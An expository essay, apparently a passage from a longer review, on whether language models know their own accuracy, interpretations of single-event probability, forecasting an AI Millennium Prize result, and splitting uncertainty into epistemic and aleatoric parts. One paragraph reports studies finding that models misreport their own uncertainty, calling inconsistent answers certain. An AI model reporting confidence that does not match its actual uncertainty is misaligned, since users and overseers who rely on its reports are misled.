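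The stored result was more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break accounted for 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model makes a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. However, stated confidence was worse than average token probability at identifying errors on these questions (AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75), so some of what the model added to its token probabilities did not help it find errors.

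### Whether a separate reader can match the model

The findings so far suggest that a model has a hidden estimate of its own accuracy. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, argue nearly the opposite. They asked DeepSeek-R1-32B 270 questions in trivia, school subjects and maths, and controlled how long it reasoned, adding "Wait" to make it continue when it tried to stop early. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to about 0.80 with a few hundred tokens of reasoning. On factual questions, longer reasoning improved the stated confidence even though it didn't improve the answers.

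They then gave the reasoning text, without the final answer or confidence, to GPT-4o mini, which listed the answers in the text and estimated how likely DeepSeek was to give each one. GPT-4o mini's uncertainty was high if the probabilities were spread over several answers. After about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, this uncertainty identified DeepSeek's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. Podolak and Verma conclude that DeepSeek had no hidden estimate, and that its stated confidence summarised the alternatives in its reasoning text.

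A tie between the model and the reader doesn't establish that. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.57, so they often disagreed about which answers were doubtful. Podolak and Verma had also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, and their sample text includes the remark "My confidence is high". A reader who sees that remark doesn't need to infer anything from the alternatives. And if a hidden sense of doubt caused DeepSeek to write "maybe it's London?", the reader would detect the doubt from the text without access to its source. The test also covers only one model and 270 questions.

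The poor result without reasoning is stronger evidence for their view, but other models did better under similar conditions. Gemma 3 27B, for example, had an AUROC of 0.71 when it rated trivia answers without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-32B was trained to reason before it answers, so it may do unusually badly when it can't.

### What would count as self-knowledge

A model's confidence report can be useful even if the model has no self-knowledge. An experienced teacher can predict which exam questions a class will get wrong just by reading them. A student has self-knowledge if she can add something the teacher couldn't see, such as that she missed the lesson on treaties. Similarly, a language model has self-knowledge if it has information about its own chance of being right that an equally capable reader of the same question, answer and reasoning would not have.

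The probes don't meet this standard. A probe that predicts success before the model answers may have picked up how hard the question is, which anyone can see. Cacioli's shuffled control rules out that the model merely learned a format, but not that it learned which questions are hard. A better control would train Gemma on another model's success rates. If Gemma then predicted its own errors just as well, it would have learned which questions are hard for models in general.

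Kumaran and colleagues' swaps come closer, since they changed the report while the visible text stayed the same. They show that the report depends on something inside the model, but not that this inner estimate is about the model's own abilities. It might record that a question mentions a famous person, which a reader could also see. To separate the two, researchers could change the ability itself by training a model to forget the geography of one country, then show it the same questions and answers as before. If its confidence fell on exactly the questions about that country's geography, with no graded examples to teach it the change, no outside reader could have predicted the drop from the text.

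It is easier to compare how well different models predict a given model's successes, but a stronger model may do better simply because it knows the right answers. To avoid this problem, researchers can take two models with different strengths and train each to predict the successes of both. If each predicts its own successes better than the other does, neither question difficulty nor general ability can explain the result.

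Damani and colleagues' second model is a partial version of such a test. It started from the same base model and learned from graded solutions, but it saw only their text. On HotpotQA, the best version of this second model had an AUROC of 0.66, against 0.69 for the confidence of the model trained with the Brier term. On maths, the second model scored higher, with 0.78 against 0.67. On unfamiliar tasks, the model's own confidence scored higher, with 0.68 against 0.60 after training on HotpotQA and 0.60 against 0.57 after training on maths. The comparison isn't clean, because the second model assessed solutions from a different trained model. An advantage that appears mainly on unfamiliar tasks could also come from training that generalises better, rather than from self-knowledge.

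Faithful calibration is the match between the confidence a model reports and its own uncertainty, whether or not its answers are accurate. A model that gives a different answer each time and calls every one certain misreports its uncertainty, even if it is right. *MetaFaith* (2025) found that models largely fail at faithful calibration and that methods which calibrate confidence against factual accuracy can make it worse. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* describes the failure as persistent. In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to express an estimate of their internal confidence, and report that the result carried over well to other question-answering tasks. This makes a model's reports more faithful, but it helps the user only as far as the internal estimate is a good guide to the truth.

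## What a probability for an event that happens once can mean

A quiz question has a fixed answer that someone could look up, and confidence can be a good or bad guide to that answer. An election next year has no answer yet, and the result will only show who won. If one forecaster gives the eventual winner a 70% chance and another gives her 60%, it isn't obvious what fact, if any, makes one number better than the other. Philosophers and mathematicians have proposed several such facts, though at least one mathematician, Bruno de Finetti, held that there is none.

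### Frequencies and tendencies

The English logician John Venn set out the frequency view in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). He took probability to belong to a long series of similar things, in which single results are irregular but their proportions settle down. On his view, the probability that a baby will be a girl is the share of girls among, say, a million births, which is very steady even though nobody can predict the sex of a particular baby.

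Richard von Mises, an Austrian mathematician, made the idea exact in *Probability, Statistics and Truth* (1928). He held that probability exists only in a "collective", an endless sequence of results that meets two conditions. The share of each result must approach a limit as the sequence goes on, and that limit must be the same in any part of the sequence picked out without looking at the results, such as every third toss. The second condition rules out patterns that a gambler could exploit. An insurer can therefore speak of the probability of death among men of forty, but von Mises wrote that the phrase "has no meaning at all for us" when applied to one man.

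This makes probability as objective as a death rate, but it doesn't help anyone who has to choose only once. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described the difficulty in 1878. A man must draw one card from one of two packs. The first has 25 red cards and one black, and the second has 25 black and one red. A red card will bring him eternal happiness and a black one eternal misery. He should obviously draw from the first pack, but he'll never draw again, so the frequency of red in a long series of draws seems irrelevant to him.

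Karl Popper, who had once held a frequency view, came to attribute probability to the conditions that produce a sequence rather than to the sequence itself. In *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (1959), he imagines a very long series of throws with a loaded die that shows a six a quarter of the time, with two or three throws of a fair die mixed in. The fair throws belong to a sequence in which the frequency of sixes is 1/4, yet their probability of a six is 1/6. A frequency theorist can exclude them by admitting only sequences produced under one unchanging set of conditions. Popper argued that this makes probability a tendency of the conditions, present on each throw, which he called a propensity. On this view, a single radioactive atom can have a 50% propensity to decay within the hour even if it is the only atom of its kind.

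Propensities therefore give one-off events a probability, but there are three objections to them. The first is that some ordinary probabilities can't be tendencies. Suppose two machines each make half of a factory's bolts, and 3% of the old machine's bolts are faulty, compared with 1% of the new machine's. The old machine has a tendency to make faulty bolts. A faulty bolt also has a 75% probability of having come from the old machine (3 ÷ (3 + 1)), but the bolt has no tendency to have come from either machine. The philosopher Paul Humphreys made this objection in *Why Propensities Cannot be Probabilities* (1985), and the usual conclusion is that at most some probabilities are propensities.

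The objection from repetition matters more for elections. Popper explained a propensity by what would happen if the same conditions recurred indefinitely, but no two elections have exactly the same conditions. Broad conditions such as "a sitting president in a weak economy" do recur, but other features of this election may matter as much. If the conditions include the entire state of the country on polling day, the propensity is specific to this election, but nobody can test a claim about its size. If the complete conditions determine the result, the propensity is 0 or 1, as Popper accepted. It can be 70% only if the same conditions could lead to either winner.

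### Chance as a guide to belief

The American philosopher David Lewis asked what job a chance would have to do, whatever it turns out to be. His answer, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), is the Principal Principle. Let *C* be a reasonable person's starting degrees of belief, *A* an event, *X* the proposition that the chance of *A* at some time is *x*, and *E* any other admissible evidence. Then

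C(A | X and E) = x

Someone who is certain that a bent coin has a 70% chance of landing heads should believe to degree 0.7 that the next toss will land heads. A run of ten tails shouldn't change that, since past tosses are evidence about the next one only because they are evidence about the chance. Evidence of this kind is called admissible. A friend's report that the coin has already landed tails is inadmissible, because it is direct evidence about the result.

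The principle also covers people who don't know the chance. If a forecaster is 80% sure that the chance of some event is 5%, and 20% sure that it is 50%, her degree of belief in the event should be the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.14. A probability distribution over possible values of a probability, like hers, is a second-order distribution. It has a clear meaning only if the event has an objective chance.

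Lewis held that chances change with time. In his example, a person enters a labyrinth at eleven o'clock and tosses a coin at each fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% at the start, falls to 26% after some bad turns and rises to 78% by 11:45, when the centre is near. The person arrives at 11:49, and the chance is 100% from then on. The chances in an election could move in the same way, so one forecaster in March and another in October might give different numbers and both be right. Lewis explained how chance should guide belief, but he gave no way to measure the chance of a particular election result. He also thought that a deterministic world would contain no chances except 0 and 1.

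The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained probability without appealing to chance. He opened his *Theory of Probability* (1974) with the claim that probability does not exist. In his view, only people's degrees of belief exist, and he defined these through betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a candidate wins. A person's probability that the candidate will win is the price she would name for the ticket if someone else then decided whether she had to buy or sell it at that price.

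Degrees of belief are personal, but they must be consistent with each other. Suppose a man gives a candidate a 60% probability of winning and a 50% probability of losing. He'll pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the candidate wins, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if the candidate loses. Exactly one ticket pays out, so he spends $1.10 to get $1.00 and loses ten cents whoever wins. If his probabilities added up to less than 100%, an opponent could profit the same way by buying both tickets from him. De Finetti showed that a person avoids such sure losses exactly when their degrees of belief obey the rules of probability. The confidences that Damani's trained model gave to rival answers summed to more than 100%, so they would fail this test.

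On this view a one-off event poses no special problem, because a person can price a ticket on anything that will have a definite result. But coherence permits nearly any probability. Someone who gives the candidate a 5% chance and her opponents 95% is as coherent as someone who gives each side 50%. De Finetti's answer was that people who learn from shared evidence tend to converge. If two people agree that the order of a series of results is irrelevant, and neither rules out any long-run frequency in advance, a long enough record will bring their forecasts together. This helps with coins and insurance, but when there is no record of similar events, the two people have no such evidence to bring their forecasts closer.

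It is also unclear whether a language model has degrees of belief in de Finetti's sense. He defined them by what someone would do at a given price. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that several leading models did not become less willing to answer when the penalty for an error rose. If a model's stated 70% doesn't affect how it acts when something is at stake, the number lacks the connection to behaviour that de Finetti's definition requires.

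### The reference class problem

An insurer can estimate the probability that a particular flight will crash by looking up how often similar flights have crashed. But the flight is similar to others in many ways. The figures below are invented.

| Class the flight belongs to | Flights | Crashes | Crashes per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| All airliners | 300 million | 60 | 0.2 |
| This model of aircraft | 10 million | 10 | 1.0 |
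| This airline | 20 million | 2 | 0.1 |

All three frequencies are correct, and the highest is ten times the lowest. The German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Here that would be this model flown by this airline. But suppose the airline bought the aircraft recently and has flown the model only 40,000 times, without a crash. The observed rate is zero, which no insurer would believe is the true rate. The probability of no crashes in that many flights would be 96% if the true rate were one per million and 99.6% if it were a tenth of that, so the record barely helps to distinguish the two rates. The insurer can't work out the combined rate from the other rows either. The airline may train its pilots so well that the model's faults don't matter, or its good record may come entirely from its other aircraft.

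Venn had seen the problem in the nineteenth century. His example was whether John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption, would live to sixty-one. Smith can be grouped with other fifty-year-old Englishmen or with other people who have consumption, and Venn pointed out that any person has an indefinite number of such attributes.

The choice of reference class can affect how long someone spends in prison. In December 1991, officers at JFK airport in New York caught Charles Shonubi smuggling heroin. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips. Prosecutors offered figures for other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over the same period. The courts argued over the estimate in five proceedings, and legal scholars have argued since about whether those smugglers were the right reference class. Shonubi was also a toll collector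 on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody proposed using the average amount of heroin that toll collectors carry. That class is clearly wrong, but it is hard to state a rule that picks the right one.

One proposal is to use every relevant feature, meaning every feature that affects the frequency. For the price of a house, the number of bathrooms is relevant and the owner's eye colour isn't. This proposal excludes the toll collectors but doesn't help with the aircraft, because airline and model are both relevant and too few aircraft share both.

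The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007) that every interpretation of probability faces the reference class problem unless it gives no guidance, though people often treat the problem as a fault of the frequency theory alone. A propensity depends on which conditions count as the same set-up, and choosing those conditions means choosing a reference class. De Finetti's bettor can ignore reference classes and name any coherent price, but his theory doesn't determine which one she should name. If her degrees of belief must also follow known frequencies, she needs to know which frequencies to use.

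Hájek separates two problems here. The first is what the probability of the crash really is. He answers that the flight has no single probability of crashing. It has only conditional probabilities, such as the probability given that it is an airliner's flight, given the aircraft model, or given the airline. The second problem, which this answer leaves unsolved, is which of these probabilities should guide an insurer or passenger.

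Calibration doesn't determine which class of events to use for the probability of a single event. When a forecaster's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, that is a frequency among the events to which this forecaster gave 70%. Suppose this forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, and another forecaster, equally well calibrated, gives the same candidate 55%. The election then belongs to both forecasters' classes, and their accurate records don't show which probability is better for this election.

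### Whether chance is in the world or in the description

If Hájek is right that probabilities are always relative to some condition, aleatoric uncertainty may likewise be relative to a description, since it was defined as what remains after everything in a given description is known. The rival view is that some aleatoric uncertainty would remain under any description.

Determinists hold that complete knowledge would leave no uncertainty. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position of every particle and every force acting on it, and could calculate the whole future. Common examples of chance, such as coin tosses, dice, air turbulence and the noise in an electronic sensor, follow deterministic laws of classical physics. In 2007, the statistician Persi Diaconis and two colleagues described a machine that tosses a coin so regularly that it lands the same way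 up every time. On the determinist view, people call uncertainty aleatoric when they have stopped trying to reduce it, and the label describes the limits of their measurements.

The reply comes from quantum mechanics, in which two atoms of the same radioactive element can be alike in every respect that physics describes, yet one decays today and the other lasts a century. On the standard interpretation, nothing explains the difference, so knowing more wouldn't help anyone predict it. Experiments on pairs of entangled particles have made it hard to argue that hidden causes exist, because under mild assumptions the results rule out any theory in which the particles carry their measurement outcomes with them and no influence travels faster than light.

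Quantum chance can also affect events much larger than atoms, because small differences grow quickly in many ordinary systems. The physicist Michael Berry calculated that ignoring the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would ruin a prediction of a gas molecule's path after a few dozen collisions. Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips argued in 2014 that even the 50% probability of heads when a person tosses a coin may come from quantum randomness, which affects the timing of signals in the person's nerves.

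Physics hasn't settled the matter, because some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic. In the version that David Bohm developed in 1952, particles always have exact positions, which fix every result, and influences travel faster than light. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result occurs in some branch of reality. Bohm's version is especially hard to classify under the usual definitions, because uncertainty due to missing knowledge can normally be reduced by more information. The uncertainty in his version concerns a fact that already exists, so it seems epistemic. But the theory also implies that nobody can learn the positions more precisely than the ordinary quantum probabilities allow, so more information could never reduce the uncertainty.

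Some philosophers think that chance doesn't need indeterministic physics. Christian List and Marcus Pivato argued in *Emergent Chance* (2015) that a system can be deterministic at the level of particles and still have real chances at a higher level. A state of the economy, for instance, fits a huge number of arrangements of particles, only some of which lead to a recession. If economics is right to describe the world in economic terms, they say, its chances are as objective as its other facts. Lewis would not have called these probabilities chances.

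In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen offer engineers a practical distinction that depends on the modeller's judgment. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by collecting data or improving the model, and aleatoric if she doesn't. Uncertainty about the strength of the concrete in a planned building is aleatoric. Once the building stands, an engineer can drill out samples and test them, so the uncertainty becomes epistemic.

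They answer yes to the question in their title, because the boundary affects the calculation. Suppose a hospital has two emergency generators, each with a 10% probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the 10% instead reflects doubt about whether the fuel in their shared tank is contaminated, they fail together, and the probability that both fail is 10%. The figure for one generator is the same in either case. Missing knowledge often concerns something that many events share, so a modeller who treats those events as independent will underestimate the risk that everything goes wrong at once.

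This is probably the most useful account for forecasts, since it requires no position on quantum mechanics. But it makes the distinction depend on what a person can investigate, at what cost and for what purpose. An election forecaster who can't commission a poll will divide the same uncertainty differently from a newspaper that can, and neither is wrong.

### The Millennium Problem forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous mathematical problems. The blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, but it doesn't give the exact wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* includes an earlier question to an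 expert panel about the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the problems. That condition is easier to meet than solving one outright.

AI solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. The company released it with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Quanta Magazine reported the result the same day in *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a second Millennium Prize Problem, on 20 November.

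A closely related question had a different outcome. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* at one point showed a 3% market probability of an award before 2027. Its rules required an official announcement from the Clay institute and, by default, a proof of the original statement rather than a disproof. OpenAI's result was a disproof, and the company said it wouldn't claim the money. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reported that the prizes were still unclaimed on 3 December. A forecaster could therefore have been right about the prize despite being wrong about the mathematics.

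Someone could easily have arrived at 5%. Before 2026, mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in about 26 years. That is roughly 4% a year, or 2% for the half of 2026 that remained. AI systems had solved none, so a frequency for AI alone would have been zero. A third reference class, hard mathematical tests that AI had passed sooner than expected, suggested a higher probability. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls predicting that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% a year early. He still gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem by the end of 2027.

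The interpretations differ on what the 5% was. Von Mises would have said it had no meaning, since there is only one 2026. De Finetti would have read it as a price, 5 cents for a ticket that turned out to pay $1. Popper and Lewis would have looked for a tendency or chance in the state of the world that summer. The events leading up to the proof give some idea of what that tendency or chance would have depended on.

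Part of the uncertainty came from missing knowledge. Willison (2026) reports in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge had been working on closely related problems for almost a year, with heavy use of AI, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Few outsiders knew of it. Chance also played no part in whether the equations can develop a singularity, because a mathematical statement is true or false whatever happens in the world.

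Other parts look more accidental. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours on 1 September that two of the problems had been resolved. Its agents, up to 10,000 at a time, found the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. The model behind them had been in training only since late August, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Even people who knew this were surprised. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, a researcher at the company. Without the rumours, OpenAI might have started months later, or a different group might have finished first. Language models also usually pick their words with random numbers, so a second attempt from the same start might have failed. But a program normally calculates those numbers from a starting value, and anyone who knew that value could have predicted the numbers.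 This last uncertainty therefore counts as chance only if the description of the system leaves out the starting value.

What the result says about the forecasters is a simpler matter. Compare the 5% forecast with one of 50%. The probability of what happened was 0.05 on the first and 0.50 on the second, so the evidence favours the second by

0.50 ÷ 0.05 = 10 to 1

How much this result should change a person's view depends on what they believed before. Someone who thought the 5% forecaster was four times as likely to have the better number should now favour the 50% forecaster by 10 to 4, or 2.5 to 1. Someone who favoured the 5% forecaster by 100 to 1, because of a long record, should still favour that forecaster by 10 to 1. If no AI had solved a problem, the evidence would have favoured the 5% forecast, but only by 0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9 to 1. The Brier scores for the actual outcome also favour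 the 50% forecast, which scores 0.25 against 0.90 for the 5% forecast (lower is better).

The outcome would refute only a forecast of 0%, so it refutes neither of these. One in twenty of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 5% should occur, and this may have been one of them. Among hundreds of such events, some will occur, and people write about those. Alexander picked this example because the forecasters had missed.

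A longer record would be more informative. If ten events each had a 5% probability and were independent, three or more of them would occur only about 1% of the time, so three such surprises would be strong evidence against the forecaster. Forecasts of AI progress, however, are not independent, like the generators that share one fuel tank. If AI research speeds up for a reason that nobody foresaw, many of the forecasts fail together, and ten misses may be little more evidence than one. Todd found that forecasters had underestimated AI on most of the questions he reviewed. In a December 2024 survey of over a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when a problem of this kind would be solved was about 2054. These results are much clearer evidence of a shared error about the speed of progress than of what the right probability for 2026 would have been.

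### The dispute over extinction probabilities

A probability is even harder to assess when the event can't produce a record at all. Some AI researchers give a probability that AI will cause human extinction, and governments have begun to hear these numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy.

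Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is induction from a reference class, as when an insurer uses past car accidents. No reference class exists for extinction by AI, because nothing like it has happened, and comparisons with the extinction of animal species or with the industrial revolution assume the similarity in dispute. The second is deduction from a theory, as when an astronomer calculates the risk a particular asteroid poses from its orbit and the laws of motion. Nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. The third is subjective judgment, and they think a precise number makes a guess look like a measurement.

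In their view, a forecaster's record doesn't justify the judgment, because good scores on ordinary questions are weak evidence of skill with very small probabilities. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose the right probability for each of 100 unrelated disasters is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. She is wrong by a factor of ten, but her expected Brier score is worse by only (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. On average, one of the hundred disasters would happen if her forecasts were right, compared with 0.1 under the right probabilities. Usually none happens, which does little to show which forecasts are better. In a 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, and no score available today can show which group is closer.

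Narayanan and Kapoor's last argument is political. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can check and contest, and that a stranger's degree of belief does not qualify. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one.

Alexander had defended such probabilities four months earlier in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He starts from the fact that people need to say how likely they think something is. Someone who refuses to give a number will say "unlikely" or "a small but real risk" instead, which expresses the same judgment less precisely. A listener can't tell whether "small" means one in ten or one in ten thousand, though the difference might affect what they should do.

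He also rejects the complaint that people who give a number are claiming more knowledge than they have. He compares a coin known to be fair, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose two outcomes someone has randomly labelled heads and tails. The right probability of heads is 50% for all three, although a person knows a great deal about the first and almost nothing about the last. A probability isn't meant to show how much information it is based on, so a person who wants to know that should ask separately. Some people's numbers are also demonstrably better than others'. If forecasters with a strong record on one-off events give 5% to one war and 40% to another, he thinks it would be perverse to call both figures meaningless.

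The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Alexander doesn't claim that anyone has measured the risk of extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't need to deny that a person can have a degree of belief about it. De Finetti's theory supplies the meaning Alexander wants but little of the authority a policy needs, since estimates of 0.38% and 3% can both be coherent. De Finetti's betting test doesn't help with extinction either, because nobody would be left to collect on a bet that it would happen.

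They differ over what a government should do without a trustworthy number. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion if the danger is real. On a simple comparison of costs, the rule is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is above 0.1%, so a government that rejects it on cost grounds is acting as if the probability were lower. Both groups in the tournament would accept this rule. If the rule cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 1%, which falls between the two groups' estimates, and the choice would depend on which estimate the government trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in this second case. In the first, rough probabilities are good enough, and the rule is close to the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, although it would still fail their test if the risk turned out to be negligible.

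The Millennium Problem forecast gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since it suggests that skilled forecasters can do badly on questions about AI even a few months ahead. But the forecasters underestimated AI, so distrusting their numbers is not in itself a reason to think the danger is small.

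## What recorded outcomes can reveal about epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Suppose every event has a probability *p*, relative to some fixed description such as everything visible on an X-ray. Uncertainty that remains when *p* is known is aleatoric, and uncertainty about *p* is epistemic. A forecaster who says 50% may know that *p* is 50%, or may think *p* is equally likely to be 0% or 100%. If each event happens only once, no record of outcomes, however long, can distinguish these two states.

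### Why one outcome per case is not enough

The proof needs only the rule for averaging probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives weight *w₁* to the possibility that the event's probability is *p₁*, weight *w₂* to *p₂*, and so on. These weights form a second-order distribution. The probability that the event happens is

P(yes) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = m

where *m* is the mean of the distribution. The only other possible outcome is "no", which has probability 1 − m. The mean therefore fixes the probability of everything anyone could observe about this event, and the spread of the distribution makes no difference.

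Now take *n* events that look alike to the forecaster. Each has its own *p*, drawn independently from the same distribution, and each happens once. The probability of a particular record with *s* yeses is

m^s × (1 − m)^(n − s)

The spread has no effect here either. Two distributions with the same mean give every possible record exactly the same probability, so no record can favour one over the other. More data improves the estimate of *m* and does nothing else. (Tossing one bent coin many times is different, because all the tosses share a single *p*.)

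*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The model gives 50% to a large group of scans. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, with a true probability of 50%, or half may show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. In both cases, the model is perfectly calibrated, and with one label per scan, about half the labels are positive.

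Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, compare two possible worlds. In one, the probability of rain is 50% every day. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so each day's probability of rain is 0 or 1. Nobody could tell from weather records which world they lived in.

Single outcomes can still show that some of the uncertainty was epistemic. A forecaster who knows the true probability *p* has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) because of chance alone, and any other forecast has a higher expected score. Apart from sampling error, the average of p(1 − p) is therefore no higher than the best Brier score anyone achieves from the same scans. If a radiologist scores 0.10 and the model scores 0.25, chance accounts for at most 0.10 of the model's score. But no Brier score above zero proves that chance accounts for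 any of it, because a better radiologist might score lower.

### What a second label adds

The ambiguous and clear-cut scans become easy to tell apart if each scan gets two independent labels, for example from two doctors who don't confer. The table also includes a middle case.

| True probabilities of the scans | A single label is positive | Both labels positive | Both labels negative | Labels differ |
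|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Half 20%, half 80% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Half 0%, half 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

For a scan with probability *p*, both labels are positive with probability *p*². The average of *p*² over all the scans is the square of the mean plus the variance. In the middle case, that is

(0.2² + 0.8²) ÷ 2 = 0.34 = 0.25 + 0.09

The 0.25 is the square of the mean, and the 0.09 is the variance, since each scan's probability lies 0.3 from the mean. A hundred pairs would usually be enough to distinguish the middle case from the ambiguous one, because about 32 would disagree in the middle case and 50 in the ambiguous one, with a typical sampling error of five.

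This works only if the labels are independent. If the second doctor copies the first doctor's report, the labels always match and ambiguous scans look clear-cut. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a subtler failure. An urn holds one red ball and one green ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. The probability that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. A coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, also has a 1/3 probability of landing heads on its first two tosses. Every longer sequence of heads and tails likewise has the same probability as the corresponding sequence of reds and greens.

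The coin has a fixed bias that the observer doesn't know. With the urn, the observer can count the balls before every draw, so nothing is hidden, but the long-run share of red depends on chance in the early draws. Dawid gives the practical example of a student who resits an exam and gains confidence from each pass. Even a long series of her results can't show whether she had a fixed ability that nobody knew or became good through lucky early passes. We can use repeated outcomes to tell ignorance from chance only if one outcome doesn't influence the next.

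Pairs of labels reveal only the mean and variance of the true probabilities. Suppose 18% of scans have a true probability of 0%, 64% have 50% and 18% have 100%. The mean is again 50% and the variance is again 0.09, so pairs can't distinguish this case from the middle case. Three labels per scan can't either, because both distributions are symmetric. Four labels per scan can, since the probability that all four are positive is 0.206 in the middle case and 0.220 in the new one.

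### The entropy decomposition

Researchers often express the two kinds of uncertainty as parts of a total, using entropy. For a yes-or-no event, entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 bit at 50%, and it falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For a second-order distribution with mean *m*, the decomposition is

H(m) = average of H(p) + [H(m) − average of H(p)]

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the average of H(p) is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain on average if someone revealed *p*. The term in brackets is the epistemic part.

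The total is 1 bit in all the X-ray examples because the mean is always 50%. If every scan is at 50%, the average of H(p) is also 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If half the scans are at 0% and half at 100%, every H(p) is zero, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. If half are at 20% and half at 80%, every H(p) is about 0.72 bits, so about 0.72 bits are aleatoric and 0.28 are epistemic.

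Ahdritz and colleagues also use a version based on the Brier score, which replaces H(p) with 4p(1 − p). The aleatoric part is then exactly twice the share of pairs that disagree. In the middle case it is 2 × 0.32 = 0.64, leaving 0.36 for the epistemic part. Two labels per scan are therefore enough to measure this version, but not the version based on ordinary entropy. With entropy, the aleatoric part is 0.72 bits in the middle case and 0.64 bits for the mixture of 0%, 50% and 100%, even though both produce the same distribution of label pairs.

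### k-snapshots and higher-order calibration

Ahdritz and colleagues call a set of *k* independent labels for one case a k-snapshot. They use snapshots to test models that output a second-order distribution, such as "20% or 80%, equally likely". A model is higher-order calibrated if each distribution it outputs matches the spread of true probabilities across the cases that receive it. For example, among all scans given the answer above, half must have a true probability of 20% and half a true probability of 80%. Ordinary calibration would require only that half of the scans turn out positive.

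If a model meets this standard, its aleatoric estimate equals the true aleatoric uncertainty averaged over all cases that receive the same prediction. Its epistemic estimate shows how much the true probabilities vary among those cases. This holds without any assumption about how the data arise. But the estimates can't be used to tell whether a particular scan is one of the 20% or one of the 80%, because the model gives them all the same prediction.

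The simplest way to get such a model is to start with an ordinary one and group the cases it scores alike. The developer collects snapshots from each group and uses the observed shares of positive labels as the second-order distribution. With few labels per snapshot, the shares are crude, since two labels can only give 0%, 50% or 100%. The bound on the resulting error shrinks with the square root of *k*, so halving it takes four times as many labels.

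Ahdritz and colleagues tested this on 10,000 small pictures of objects such as trucks and deer, each labelled by at least 50 people. Larger snapshots gave more accurate estimates of aleatoric uncertainty, and going beyond two labels clearly helped. The pictures with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects at odd angles or in close crops, which people recognised easily. Those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurred or otherwise ambiguous, and people disagreed about them. In this experiment, the "true" probability of a label is the share of people who chose it for that picture. The uncertainty is aleatoric relative to a picture 32 pixels wide, even though there was a definite fact about whether the animal in front of the camera was a deer.

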